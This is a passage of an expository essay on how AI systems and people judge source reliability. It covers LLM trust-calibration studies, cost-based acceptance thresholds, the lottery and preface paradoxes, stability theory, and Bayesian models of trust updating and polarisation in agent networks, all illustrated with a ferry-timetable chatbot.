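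The models were nearly exact when Potash stated all the numbers, but their errors grew about fivefold when he replaced the rates with phrases such as "usually". The larger errors were equivalent to answering 67% when the truth was 50%. These figures also include problems about hidden faults in machines and other unknowns. Part of the error comes from putting a number on a vague word. Samet's captains did this too, and their numbers differed widely. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most self-consistent answers. But Potash's sources never changed or specialised, and he supplied their records, so his test doesn't show whether a model's opinion of a real newspaper is accurate.

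*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested models with partners whose reliability varied by task and over time. In one of its 324 scenarios, a software change affects a partner's work in only one area, so the partner's results elsewhere aren't evidence about that area. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best available choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, while six other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. The test scored decisions about when to rely on a partner or pay for a check, and it gave the models the rules that governed each partner's reliability.

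Even a calibrated score helps only if the model gives it the right weight. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, how often a predictor was right on questions with four options. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, so its suggestion should have no effect, and a less accurate predictor should push the model away from the answer it suggests. Both models moved towards the suggestion even when the stated accuracy was zero. For Qwen, raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% had a quarter of the effect that Bayes' rule requires; for Gemma, it had 7% of the required effect.

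A system can also build its estimates from experience. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a memory that estimates how reliable six small AI advisors are and updates those estimates using feedback on whether their advice was correct. As the advisors received more misleading information, both their accuracy and the estimates fell. But when misleading information was common, the estimates stayed above the advisors' real accuracy.

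For real outlets, researchers have mostly compared models' ratings with experts' ratings. Ashkinaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41. But a model can agree with experts without its ratings matching how often an outlet is right, and *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) treats such agreement only as alignment with one professional standard.

The missing test would compare a model's estimates with real sources' records. Researchers would draw claims at random from everything each source had published, sort them by topic, type and date, and check independently whether each was true. They would then ask the model how often each source is right on each kind of question, without showing it the claims, since it might recognise a true claim and rate the source accordingly. If the estimates are calibrated, sources that the model scores around 0.8 on a topic will be right about 80% of the time on that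 topic. The researchers would also compare the model with a scorer like Ann, who gives every source the average, to see whether its estimates help people choose between sources. Testing claims published after the model's training ended would show whether its estimates had gone out of date.

Most of the effort would go into checking claims. For a source that is right 80% of the time, checking 100 random claims on one topic would estimate its reliability only to within about 8 percentage points. Doing that for 50 sources on 10 topics would take 50,000 checks. Testing calibration alone could take far fewer, because researchers could pool claims from sources with similar scores.

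## What does an acceptance threshold do, and where does it fail?

Suppose those checks are finished and the travel company's scores are calibrated. The company still has to choose how high a score must be before its chatbot accepts a claim. So far its threshold has been 0.7, but nobody has given a reason for that number.

### Setting the threshold from the cost of mistakes

A page lists a Sunday ferry, and the chatbot must accept or reject the claim. Rejecting it here means acting as if nobody had made it, not believing the opposite. If the chatbot accepts the claim and there is no Sunday ferry, the customer has to pay £90 for an extra night in a hotel. If the chatbot rejects the claim and the ferry does run, she takes a private boat and spends £10 more than she needed to.

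Let *F* be the cost of accepting a falsehood, *R* the cost of rejecting a truth, and *p* the probability that the claim is true. Accepting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and rejecting costs *pR*. Accepting is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pR*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *R*)

If *F* is £90 and *R* is £10, the chatbot should accept the claim when its probability is above 0.9. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a false claim about a drug dose does 99 times as much harm as leaving out a true one, the threshold is 0.99.

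By the same formula, the company's threshold of 0.7 makes sense only if accepting a false answer does about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. At that ratio, accepting all of site A's timetable answers, of which 55% were right, would do nearly twice as much harm as rejecting them all.

### Belief as high confidence

Philosophers have a similar idea about belief in general. Confidence comes in degrees, though people usually talk as if they either believe something or don't. John Locke proposed that to believe something is to have a high enough degree of confidence in it, and Richard Foley developed this into the *Lockean thesis* (Hawthorne and Bovens, 1999, *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*). On this view, if your threshold is 90% and you are 93% confident that the ferry runs on Sunday, you believe that it does.

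Any particular threshold looks arbitrary. Rosanna Keefe points out that it is hard to explain why belief should start at 0.75 and not 0.749, and that only complete certainty escapes the problem. But if belief required certainty, we would believe very little. Keefe thinks our talk of belief is vague and that some beliefs are borderline.

The cost formula gives a chatbot a less arbitrary threshold, but it would be odd if whether you believe the ferry runs on Sunday depended on the price of a hotel room. It seems better to use the formula to decide when to act on a claim, and to base the claim's probability only on the evidence.

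Another objection concerns what Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, calls merely statistical evidence. Suppose 100 people are on the ferry and the crew knows that 95 of them haven't paid, but not which 95. Each passenger then has a 95% chance of being a fare dodger. Most of us still wouldn't believe that the woman by the window had dodged the fare, and we would object if the crew fined her on this evidence alone. Raising the threshold doesn't fully remove the discomfort, because the same example works with 999 dodgers among 1,000 passengers.

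A source's score is also a statistic about a group of claims. If a site is right 95% of the time, we have reason to expect its next claim to be true, but the score contains no information specific to that claim. This causes a more practical problem, whether or not it prevents us from believing the claim.

### Unlikely claims from reliable sources

Suppose bad weather stops the ferry on 1% of winter days. Each morning, a harbour website announces whether the ferry will sail, and it is right 90% of the time on both good days and bad ones. If it announces a cancellation today, the chance that the ferry won't sail is about 8%, not the 90% you might expect.

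To see why, consider 1,000 winter days. The ferry fails to sail on 10 of them, and the site correctly announces 9 of these cancellations. On the other 990 days, it wrongly announces a cancellation 99 times. So only 9 of its 108 cancellation notices are right. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

The site's score of 0.9 is still accurate, because 900 of its 1,000 announcements were right. But the score averages sailing announcements and cancellation notices, which are very different. When the site lists the ferry as sailing, it is right 891 times out of 892. A system that accepts everything from sources scoring above 0.85 would accept both kinds of announcement.

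A low prior probability (the probability before the report arrives) doesn't always have this effect. Suppose a newspaper that is right 90% of the time reports that ticket 417 won a draw with 1,000 tickets. The report raises the probability that 417 won from 0.001 to 0.9. If the newspaper had made a mistake, it could have printed any of 999 wrong numbers, so it would very rarely have printed 417 by accident. The harbour site, by contrast, can be wrong on a normal day only by announcing a cancellation. So we need to know how often a source would make the same claim if it were false, as well as how surprising the claim is.

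The remedy is to apply the threshold to the claim's probability after taking all this into account, rather than to the source's score. The system then needs a reasonable prior for each claim, and its priors may be wrong too. But a system that uses only the source's score is in effect also using a prior, and a very bad one for rare events.

### Accepted claims that can't all be true

Even when every claim's probability is correct, accepting claims one at a time can produce a set that almost certainly contains errors. Suppose the chatbot writes a guide to the island that contains 100 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. Every claim passes a threshold of 0.9, but we should expect about five to be false, and the chance that the whole guide is correct is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. For the guide to have a 95% chance of being entirely correct, each claim would need a probability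 of about 0.9995.

The problem arises even with a few claims. If a day trip depends on a ferry, a bus and a museum's opening hours, and the chatbot is 92% sure of each, the trip has a 78% chance of working if the claims are independent. If they all come from one timetable that could be out of date, they may be true or false together, and the chance could be as high as 92%.

Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox* is a case where the accepted claims are certain to include a false one. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so anyone with a threshold of 0.99 accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together, these claims imply that no ticket will win, but one will. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because it recurs in a larger lottery. At a threshold of 0.9999, just over 10,000 tickets are enough.

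The paradox depends on three plausible principles: that we may accept whatever is very likely, that we shouldn't accept a contradiction, and that if we accept two claims separately, we should accept them together. They can't all be right. Kyburg rejected the third, so in his view we may accept, for each ticket, that it will lose without accepting that they all will. Foley also rejected the third. Others, including John Pollock, rejected the first and held that high probability isn't enough for acceptance.

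David Makinson's *preface paradox*, from 1965, makes Kyburg's answer look more natural. An author has checked every statement in her new book and believes each one. But her earlier books all contained mistakes, so she writes in the preface that this one surely does too. If the book has 300 independent statements and she is 99% sure of each, there is a 95% chance that at least one is wrong. Her beliefs can't all be true, but she seems entirely reasonable, and dropping the warning or no longer believing what she had checked would be worse.

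Lotteries can also help us measure somebody's threshold. If you believe that a given ticket will lose when there are ten tickets but not when there are nine, your threshold is between 0.889 and 0.9. Hawthorne and Bovens used versions of both paradoxes in this way to work out how belief corresponds to degrees of confidence.

An AI system runs into trouble when it discards the probabilities. If it saves every accepted claim as a plain fact and then reasons from several of them, it is following the third principle, whether or not its designers intended this. Keeping the probabilities would let it calculate that when a conclusion depends on 20 claims, each with a probability of 0.95, there is only about a 36% chance that all of them are true.

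### Weak sources that agree

A threshold on each source can also make a system reject too much. Suppose two independent sites, each right 80% of the time, list a Sunday ferry, and the chatbot starts with even odds that it runs. With a threshold of 0.9, the chatbot rejects both sites and its estimate stays at 0.5. But a site that is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to list the ferry if it runs as if it doesn't, so each report multiplies the odds by four. Two reports raise them from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of 0.94, which is above the threshold. Three independent sites that are each right 70% of the time would also be enough, with a combined probability of 0.93. If one site copied another, its report would add nothing.

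The system can also accept the less likely answer. Suppose a ferry runs on either Saturday or Sunday, each equally likely beforehand. One site that is right 90% of the time lists Saturday, and two that are right 80% of the time list Sunday. If the sites' errors are independent, the odds favour Sunday 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. A system that ignores sources with reliability below 0.85 excludes both Sunday reports and accepts Saturday. If one site that passes the threshold lists Saturday and another lists Sunday, the system accepts both days.

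Again, it is better to combine the evidence before applying the threshold. In the example of the harbour site's cancellation notices, where the prior was 0.01, three independent notices of the same quality raise the probability to 0.88, and a fourth raises it to 0.985. But someone has to work out whether the sources are independent, which is much harder than comparing a score with 0.9. This is one reason people use simple thresholds.

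### Sources that exploit the threshold or change

All these calculations assume that a source's past accuracy predicts the accuracy of its next claim. But a publisher who knows about the threshold can raise a source's score with easy, true claims so that its false ones are accepted too. Suppose a hotel's website publishes 950 correct tide times, addresses and opening hours, along with 50 false claims about the hotel. Its score is 0.95, and the chatbot accepts all 50 false claims. With a threshold of 0.9, every nine true claims let the source get one false claim accepted, and tide times are easy to copy.

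No fixed threshold can prevent this. Raising the threshold to 0.99 requires the hotel to state 99 easy truths for each falsehood, but it also excludes many honest sources that write about difficult subjects. Scoring the hotel separately on claims about itself would help more.

A threshold on a source's overall score also reacts slowly when an honest source gets worse, and the delay grows with the length of the source's good record. Suppose a site has had 950 of its 1,000 claims right when a new owner takes over, and only half of its claims are true after that. Even if the company checks every new claim, the site's score stays at or above 0.9 for another 125 claims, of which about 62 are false. If the site had made 10,000 claims with the same accuracy before the change, its score would stay at or above 0.9 for another 1,250.

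The company could count only recent claims. The site's score would then fall below 0.9 after about 12 claims from the new owner if the company counted the last 100, or after about three if it counted the last 20. But scores based on only 20 claims are noisy. A site that is right 95% of the time would score below 0.9 on about one in 13 sets of 20 claims, so the company would keep excluding good sources by accident.

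### Making accepted claims fit together

Hannes Leitgeb's *stability theory* is an attempt to keep all three principles behind the lottery paradox. Under this theory, the threshold depends on the person's probabilities and on which possibilities they distinguish, so it can't be just any high number. The strongest thing a person believes must be *stable*, meaning its probability stays above one half when they learn anything compatible with it. They believe everything that follows from it and nothing else.

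This is easy to check when there are only a few possibilities. Each possibility the chatbot leaves open must be more likely than all the ones it rules out put together. Suppose the ferry runs on exactly one day, and the chatbot gives Sunday a probability of 0.6, Saturday 0.3 and Friday 0.1. It may rule out Friday, because Sunday and Saturday both have probabilities above 0.1. It may also rule out both Friday and Saturday, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. It may not rule out Saturday while leaving Friday open, because Friday is less likely than Saturday.

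With an ordinary threshold of 0.65, the chatbot would accept that the ferry doesn't run on Friday (0.9) and that it doesn't run on Saturday (0.7), but reject the obvious conclusion that it runs on Sunday (0.6). Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 both avoid this problem.

In the lottery, you can't rule out any ticket, because no ticket is more likely to win than any other. So you believe that some ticket will win but have no belief about which tickets will lose. This removes the contradiction, but what you may believe now depends on which question you ask. If you ask only whether ticket 1 will win or lose, without distinguishing the other tickets, you may believe that it will lose.

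*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life, and the preface case helps to show why. If the author distinguishes every possible combination of true and false statements in her book, she can rule out only the possibility that all 300 are false, so she can't believe any single statement that she checked. If she considers only the number of mistakes, she can believe that there are no more than six. That belief is sensible, but it is little help to a reader who wants to know whether a particular statement is true.

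Stability theory ensures that the accepted claims can all be true together, though sometimes by allowing very few of them. It can't help with the harbour site or the dishonest hotel, because it starts from probabilities that somebody has already worked out.

### Changing the threshold and withholding judgement

A simpler repair, already implied by the cost formula, is to set the threshold separately for each decision. Suppose a wrong ferry day would make one customer miss a £500 flight but cost another only £10, and rejecting a true sailing would cost each of them £10. Their thresholds are then 0.98 and 0.5. If the probability that the sailing is true falls between those thresholds, the chatbot can act on it only for the second customer. For the island guide, where a single mistake might be embarrassing or might not matter, the company can decide how many errors it will tolerate and use that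 to work out the threshold for each claim.

Raising the threshold with the stakes avoids the arbitrariness of a single number and can reduce the damage from long chains of claims. It also makes the threshold a little harder to game, since the hotel's score of 0.95 would no longer be enough when the stakes are high. But if the probabilities are wrong because the chatbot ignored base rates or the hotel padded its record, changing the threshold won't correct them.

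The chatbot could also withhold judgement and ask an employee to phone the ferry operator. Suppose the call costs £2 and always settles the question. With the original costs of £90 and £10, accepting the claim is cheaper than calling only when (1 − *p*) × 90 < 2, or when *p* is above about 0.978. Rejecting it is cheaper than calling only when 10*p* < 2, or when *p* is below 0.2. Between those values, calling is the cheapest option. This range shrinks as calls get more expensive, and it disappears at £9, because that is the average cost of either accepting or rejecting at the old threshold of 0.9.

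A system that withholds judgement can still make use of the two sites that are each right 80% of the time, provided that it saves the first report along with its probability. When the second report arrives, the combined probability is 0.94. That is high enough to accept the claim if the chatbot has nobody to call, but it is still in the middle zone if a £2 call is available. A system that replies "I don't know" and discards the report gains much less from withholding judgement.

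Calls also show how accurate the sources are, so they can help the company notice when a source's accuracy has changed. But the chatbot makes no calls about claims above 0.978, so a source whose claims all score that high could become less accurate for a long time without anyone checking it. To prevent this, the company would need to check some accepted claims at random. The middle zone doesn't solve the lottery paradox, because each ticket's probability of losing is well above that zone.

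### How well do simple rules work without scores?

A model of trust can also do without thresholds and scores entirely. *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities* (Mayo-Wilson, 2013) models a network of scientists who each study one question and must ask others about everything else. In the paper's running example, each scientist tests one pill. Those who study the same pill share their data, but others can only ask whether a neighbour in the network thinks the pill works. Each scientist eventually learns the truth about their own pill.

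He compared six rules for whom to believe. The simplest, which he named after Thomas Reid, is to adopt the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Another is to ask a neighbour who is an expert on the question, or any neighbour if none is an expert. A third is to ask the neighbour with the shortest chain of contacts to an expert. Each of these three also has a majority version, in which the scientist polls the relevant neighbours and adopts the majority's opinion.

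Mayo-Wilson proved that if nobody mishears, four of these rules eventually lead every scientist to the truth, including the rule of believing a random neighbour. The exceptions are polling all one's neighbours and polling experts where possible. Both can keep a closely connected group in a shared mistake, because each member without an expert neighbour keeps finding that most of the group agrees. A scientist who asks one person at random will eventually learn the truth from someone better informed, and it can then spread.

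In simulations with roughly 4,500 random networks of 50 to 100 scientists, the four successful rules did not differ significantly in the average time needed, except that believing a random neighbour was slower when the questions were easy. On hard questions, the experts take so long to discover the truth that the time needed to spread it hardly matters.

The results change if people sometimes mishear each other. Mayo-Wilson gave every exchange a fixed chance of error and proved that no rule based on a limited memory can then lead everyone permanently to the truth. Under each rule, the rate of false beliefs settles at a steady level. It was highest for people who believed a random neighbour, lower for those who asked experts, lower still for those who asked whoever was closest to an expert, and lowest for those who polled the closest neighbours.

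Distance matters because mistakes build up along a chain. If each exchange reverses a yes-or-no answer 5% of the time, an expert's correct answer is still correct 95% of the time after one exchange, 86% after three, and 80% after five. Networks in which scientists mostly talked to others in their own field made discoveries faster, because more of them shared data, but they passed on the results less accurately. This loss of accuracy most affected those who believed random neighbours or ordinary experts.

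In 2015, Kevin Zollman simulated people who have to choose whom to trust from a large community. In many plausible situations, those who trusted others without trying to judge their reliability did better than those who looked for the most reliable members.

These results are encouraging for simple rules, but they don't show that a chatbot should believe a random web page. The people in Mayo-Wilson's model are honest and keep asking, so they can replace a wrong answer when they hear a better one. That helps with sources that change, and a system could do the same by looking claims up again instead of storing them forever. But the model has no sources with something to sell, such as a hotel that posts tide times, and its experts always find the right answer eventually. His rules also don't use priors, so they don't address the harbour site's false alarms.

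Other rules adjust how much influence each person has. Höltgen (2021), in *Structure-sensitive testimonial norms*, proposed two that give less weight to the results of well-connected colleagues, whose mistakes can reach many people at once. In *The emergent basis of expert trust*, simulated agents learn whom to listen to by simple reinforcement. The more successful agents gain influence even though nobody keeps track records or reasons about reliability, and the effect is stronger when the agents pool what they have learned about one another. Gradual adjustment avoids the sudden jump from rejecting everything a source says to accepting all of it. But it works only if following good advice leads to better results that the learner can notice, and a chatbot rarely finds out what happened after a customer followed its advice.

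## Can a source's reliability be learned without checking its claims?

An AI system can revise its trust in a source by checking the source's past claims against known outcomes, which is called *outcome-based updating*. It can also revise its trust based on how well the source's claims fit its existing beliefs, which may be wrong. This is called *belief-based updating*. A chatbot that gets no feedback on whether its customers caught the ferry can't use the first method, but it can still trust a page less when the page contradicts its existing beliefs.

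### Checking claims against outcomes

Companies find out whether a pregnancy test works by comparing its results with who turns out to be pregnant. Suppose a new test is positive for 95 of 100 women who are pregnant and 5 of 100 who aren't. A positive result is then 19 times as likely if the woman is pregnant, so it multiplies the odds of pregnancy by 19.

The estimate of a source's reliability doesn't have to be exact. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, point out that someone who misjudges the quality of their evidence will still converge on the truth, as long as the pieces of evidence are independent and the person is right about which way each one points. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, but a listener thinks it is right only two thirds of the time. The source answers yes in eight of ten reports and no in the other two. Starting from even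 odds, a listener who knew the true rate would end up at 4,096 to 1 in favour of yes. This listener ends up at 64 to 1, which is still a probability of over 98%.

This method needs the kind of question that recurs and eventually gets answered. It doesn't help with a one-off question, such as whether Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy. Similarly, a jury may hear a witness speak about only one case. The jury might look for speech patterns that tend to accompany lying, but someone had to discover those patterns by checking other people's statements against the facts.

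Outcome-based updating also faces a regress, because the outcome must itself be learned from some source. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) note that the method treats the final outcome as certain. But nobody directly observes a pregnancy. We infer it from a growing belly and later a baby, using background knowledge. The ferry operators' records, treated as the truth in the ferry example, are also a document that somebody typed. Some philosophers have tried to end the regress with basic observations that need no support, while others reply that every observation depends on some theory. Von Sydow and colleagues take the practical view that an untested test is obviously different from an outcome we can know by ordinary standards.

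In practice, it matters how often the check is wrong. Suppose a source is right about yes-or-no questions with probability *r*, the record used to check it is right with probability *q*, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the source appears to be right this often:

*rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)

If the source's accuracy, *r*, is 0.9 and the records' accuracy, *q*, is 0.95, the source appears to be right 86% of the time. If *q* is only 0.8, the figure drops to 74%. Anyone who knows *q* can correct for this, but finding *q* means checking the records against something else. If the source and the records both copied the same outdated timetable, they will agree almost perfectly, and the source will appear highly reliable despite its errors.

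### Reliable, or tossing a coin

Belief-based updating doesn't require knowing the outcome. If a stranger tells you that the Earth is flat, you might become very slightly less sure that it is round, and you will certainly trust the stranger less. *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, describes a simple model that makes both changes at once.

In their model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a *randomiser*, whose answers have nothing to do with the truth. The listener doesn't know which. Let *h* be the probability that the claim is true before the report, *r* the probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the chance that a randomiser says yes. If the source says yes, Bayes' rule gives:

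P(claim is true) = *h*(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

P(source is reliable) = *hr* / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

Suppose a page lists a ferry on New Year's Day. The chatbot starts with a probability of 0.1 that the ferry runs (*h*) and 0.7 that the page is reliable (*r*), and *a* is 0.5. After it reads the page, its probability that the ferry runs rises to 0.39, and its probability that the page is reliable falls to 0.32.

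Of 1,000 hypothetical cases like this one, the page is reliable in 700, and in those it lists a ferry only in the 70 where there is one. In the other 300 the page is a randomiser. It lists a ferry in 150 of these, and 15 of those listings are correct by luck. So the page lists a ferry in 220 cases, and of these the listing is correct in 85 and the page is reliable in 70.

If the chatbot had thought the ferry 90% likely, the same report would have raised its trust to 0.81. Henderson and Gebharter's *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* shows that a yes raises trust when *h* is greater than *a* and lowers it when *h* is smaller, because the listener compares how often a reliable source would say yes with how often a randomiser would. If unreliable pages listed a New Year's ferry only 10% of the time, the chatbot's trust would stay at 0.7 and its belief in the ferry would rise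 to 0.73. The newspaper's report of the winning lottery ticket was convincing for the same reason.

Real sources rarely answer at random. The model uses a coin flip to represent the listener's ignorance of how an unreliable source comes up with its answers, and it can still describe partial trust. At *r* = 0.7, the chatbot expects the page to be right 85% of the time, because a randomiser is right half the time. But when the listener considers several reports on one question together, any contradiction reduces trust to zero. If a source says yes, then no, then yes, it can't be perfectly reliable, so the listener goes back to their original opinion.

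The model also leaves out sources that are usually wrong. At worst, a source in the model is uninformative, so its endorsement of a claim can never count against that claim.

### Sources that are systematically wrong

A source that is wrong more often than right is *anti-reliable*. It may be a liar or a faulty instrument. Suppose a sensor reports whether a harbour gate is open or shut, but the electrician may have wired it backwards. A backwards sensor would be very useful to anyone who knew about the mistake, since they could reverse its reports.

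The philosopher Erik Olsson proposed a model in 2011 that includes this possibility. Instead of asking whether the source is reliable, the listener spreads their trust over every possible reliability *x*, from 0 (always wrong) through 0.5 (no better than a coin) to 1 (always right). Let *b* be the listener's belief that the gate is open, *m* the average of the reliabilities they consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is, and *t*(*x*) the weight on a particular reliability. When the sensor reports that the gate is open, Olsson's two equations are:

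new *b* = *mb* / (*mb* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *b*))

new *t*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) × (*xb* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *b*)) / (*mb* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *b*))

The first equation is Bayes' rule, with average trust used in place of the sensor's unknown reliability. The second gives more weight to the reliabilities that made the report likely, given what the listener believed just before it. A report of "open" shifts weight towards high reliabilities if the listener thought the gate was probably open, and towards low ones if they thought it was probably shut. Their trust doesn't change if they thought both were equally likely.

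Suppose the listener starts with no idea about the gate and moderate trust in the sensor, with weights proportional to *x* and an average of 0.67. The gate doesn't move. The sensor reports "open" five times and then "shut" five times:

| Reports so far | Belief that the gate is open | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 open | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 open | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 open | 0.90 | 0.75 |
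| 5 open | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 5 open, 1 shut | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 5 open, 3 shut | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 5 open, 5 shut | 0.79 | 0.48 |

The ten reports are evenly split, but the listener is still 79% sure that the gate is open because the five "open" reports came first. If the five "shut" reports had come first, the listener would be 79% sure that it was shut. Someone whose trust stayed fixed at two thirds would end at 50% in either case. By the end, the listener's average trust is also below 0.5, so another "shut" report would make them slightly more confident that the gate is open.

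Order matters because the equations store belief and trust separately. After the first report, the two should be linked, because the sensor is probably good if the gate is open and probably bad if it is shut. Without that link, the listener counts the same evidence twice. The early reports raise their belief, which raises their trust, which makes the next report count for more.

A listener who remembered every report and recalculated from the beginning each time would keep the link, and the order of the reports would not matter. With the same starting trust, the odds that the gate is open after *k* reports of "open" and *n* of "shut" would be *k* + 1 to *n* + 1. After five "open" reports, the listener should therefore be 86% confident, not 99%.

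The full calculation has a more serious problem. Suppose the sensor reports "open" 700 times and "shut" 300 times. The odds that the gate is open are 701 to 301, a probability of 0.70, and a million more reports in the same proportion wouldn't change that. Someone who knew from past outcomes that the sensor was right 70% of the time would be practically certain that the gate was open. The listener can work out that the sensor is either right 70% of the time or wrong 70% of the time, but the reports look the same in both cases, so they favour one only because of the trust they started with. If they had started with no preference between a good sensor and a backwards one, they would stay at 0.5 however many reports arrived.

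In the *bootstrapping problem* of testimony, a listener tries to use a source's reports to judge the source, and then use that judgement to interpret the same reports. The listener's initial trust in the source keeps affecting the conclusion however many reports arrive, whereas more evidence usually makes a starting opinion matter less.

### Simulated agents with one source

People can't store every report and recalculate from scratch each time, so Olsson's quicker equations would be useful if they worked well enough in practice. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) tested these equations on simulated agents, simple programs that each receive ten reports from one source about one claim. They varied both the source's true reliability and the *base rate*, the proportion of runs in which the claim was true, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They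 ran each combination 1,000 times and measured the accuracy of the agents' final beliefs with the Brier score.

For comparison, other agents assumed that every source was right 66% of the time and never revised that estimate. The agents that updated their trust had very similar scores to these, and did slightly worse when the source was much better than chance. Agents applying the Bovens and Hartmann model to one report at a time performed almost identically in the same tests.

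None of the agents could cope with an anti-reliable source, one that is wrong more often than right, although Olsson's model can represent one. The table of sensor reports shows why. If the gate is shut and a backwards sensor reports "open" every time, the agent updates exactly as it would with a good sensor and an open gate, so its trust rises with every false report from the second onwards. Starting without any trust doesn't help, because an Olsson agent with no opinion about the claim learns nothing from a source it considers no better than a coin flip.

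The agents did better when Hahn and colleagues told them the base rate. Suppose an agent is told that the gate is open only 5% of the time. The first report of "open" raises its belief that the gate is open from 0.05 to 0.10 but cuts its trust in the sensor from 0.67 to 0.52. The second cuts its trust to 0.43. From then on, the agent treats "open" as evidence that the gate is shut, so the third report lowers its belief to 0.08. If the sensor is backwards, the agent has detected this without anyone checking the gate.

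But the gate is open on 5% of days. On one of those days, a good sensor would produce the same reports, and the agent would wrongly conclude that the sensor was backwards. The simulations showed both effects. When the claim was nearly always true or nearly always false, the agents' average trust came close to the source's real reliability, and they handled anti-reliable sources noticeably better than fixed-trust agents did. But large errors remained across much of the range. With a very reliable source and an extreme base rate, Olsson's agents did worse than they had without knowing the base rate, because they relied so heavily on their expectations that they almost ignored the reports.

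### Agents that talk to each other

Communication gives an agent more reports to learn from, but some may repeat evidence it has already seen. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents trying to find out whether one claim was true. The claim was true in every simulation. At each of 50 steps, an agent had a 10% chance of receiving a report from the world, and an agent that was more than 80% confident either way might tell its neighbours. Each agent also had a silent twin that received the same reports from the world but never communicated.

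When the world's reports were right 66% of the time, the communicating agents that updated their trust led at first, but those with fixed trust later overtook them. Some networks of updating agents had split into camps that treated each other's reports as evidence for the opposite conclusion, and these splits usually lasted. The silent twins with fixed trust were slowest at first. Von Sydow and colleagues expect them to do best in the very long run, because they use only the facts and can't get caught in a feedback loop, but the simulations stopped too early to show this. When the world's reports were very reliable, the updating networks didn't split and reached the truth faster than the others.

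The researchers disagreed about how to interpret the early lead. If a claim that there is a tiger in the forest is true, becoming confident quickly is valuable. But an agent that becomes confident quickly will also do so when it is wrong.

Hahn and colleagues (2024) measured these splits in networks of 30, 60 and 90 agents. They counted a network as polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another was equally sure, by the same threshold, that it was false. Silent agents with fixed trust never polarised. Silent agents that updated their trust sometimes did, and so did communicating agents with fixed trust. Combining communication with trust updating made polarisation worse, especially in larger networks. As before, updating trust made little difference to accuracy.

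Communication had this effect because the agents treated their neighbours' reports as independent. A single misleading observation could pass through several agents and return to the first one looking like new evidence. Communication helped most when agents often received new evidence. When they had a 50% chance of receiving evidence at each step and a 20% chance of communicating, communication improved accuracy in networks of every size. When Hahn and colleagues swapped those probabilities, communication no longer helped consistently if the evidence was right only 55% of the time.

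The agents had no party loyalty and their only goal was accuracy, so polarisation alone doesn't prove that people are reasoning in bad faith. It can also occur without the shortcut of storing belief and trust separately. Henderson and Gebharter used the full Bovens and Hartmann calculation for two jurors, Alice and Bob, who hear one independent report that the defendant is guilty and another that he is innocent. Alice starts out 75% sure of guilt and gives the first source a 60% chance of being reliable and the second 40%. Bob starts out 25% sure of guilt and gives the first source a 40% chance and the second 60%. With *a* at 0.4, Alice's confidence in guilt rises to 87% after the two reports, while Bob's falls to 20%.

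Alice and Bob move in opposite directions because they trust the sources differently. Even if both had started at 50%, the same two reports would have moved them to 69% and 43%. If they had agreed on how much to trust each source but disagreed about the defendant's guilt, both would have moved in the same direction.

### Do people learn this way?

Belief-based updating may be a poor way of judging sources, but people seem to do it. Collins and colleagues ran five experiments with ratings from 0 to 10, asking people about cough remedies recommended by a nurse or a drug addict. In the first two experiments, with 230 participants recruited largely through Lund University in Sweden, a reliable source made a claim 1.8 points more convincing on average, while an unreliable source made it 0.7 points less convincing. Some people apparently took the drug addict's recommendation as a reason to avoid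 the remedy. Olsson's model allows for this response, but the Bovens and Hartmann model doesn't.

Claims also changed people's opinions of the source. An expected claim raised its perceived reliability by about half a point, and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.1 points. Participants had mostly thought the unexpected claims were doubtful rather than certainly false, so they marked sources down for statements that might have been true.

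Most of these results held up when Collins and colleagues repeated the experiments with 158 online workers. The exception was the effect of unexpected claims on the source's reputation. It shrank to 0.2 points, too small to tell whether there was any effect.

The last experiment, with 416 people, never mentioned reliability. Participants read that someone had said something expected or unexpected, then rated a second, neutral claim from the same person. They found the second claim 0.64 points more convincing after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. So people adjusted their trust without being prompted and carried it over to a new subject. A comparison with people who read only the second claim suggested that most of the difference came from the unexpected claim lowering trust, but this comparison was inconclusive.

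People may also be tracking something more specific than reliability. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, imagine a politician who keeps defending her party's failed policies. A listener who tracks only reliability will conclude that she is usually wrong and expect her to criticise a party policy that worked, when in fact she would praise that too. Their model therefore describes a source by its political leaning, strength of bias and level of expertise. A fully biased source supports its side whatever the facts, an impartial expert tells the truth, and an impartial non-expert answers at random.

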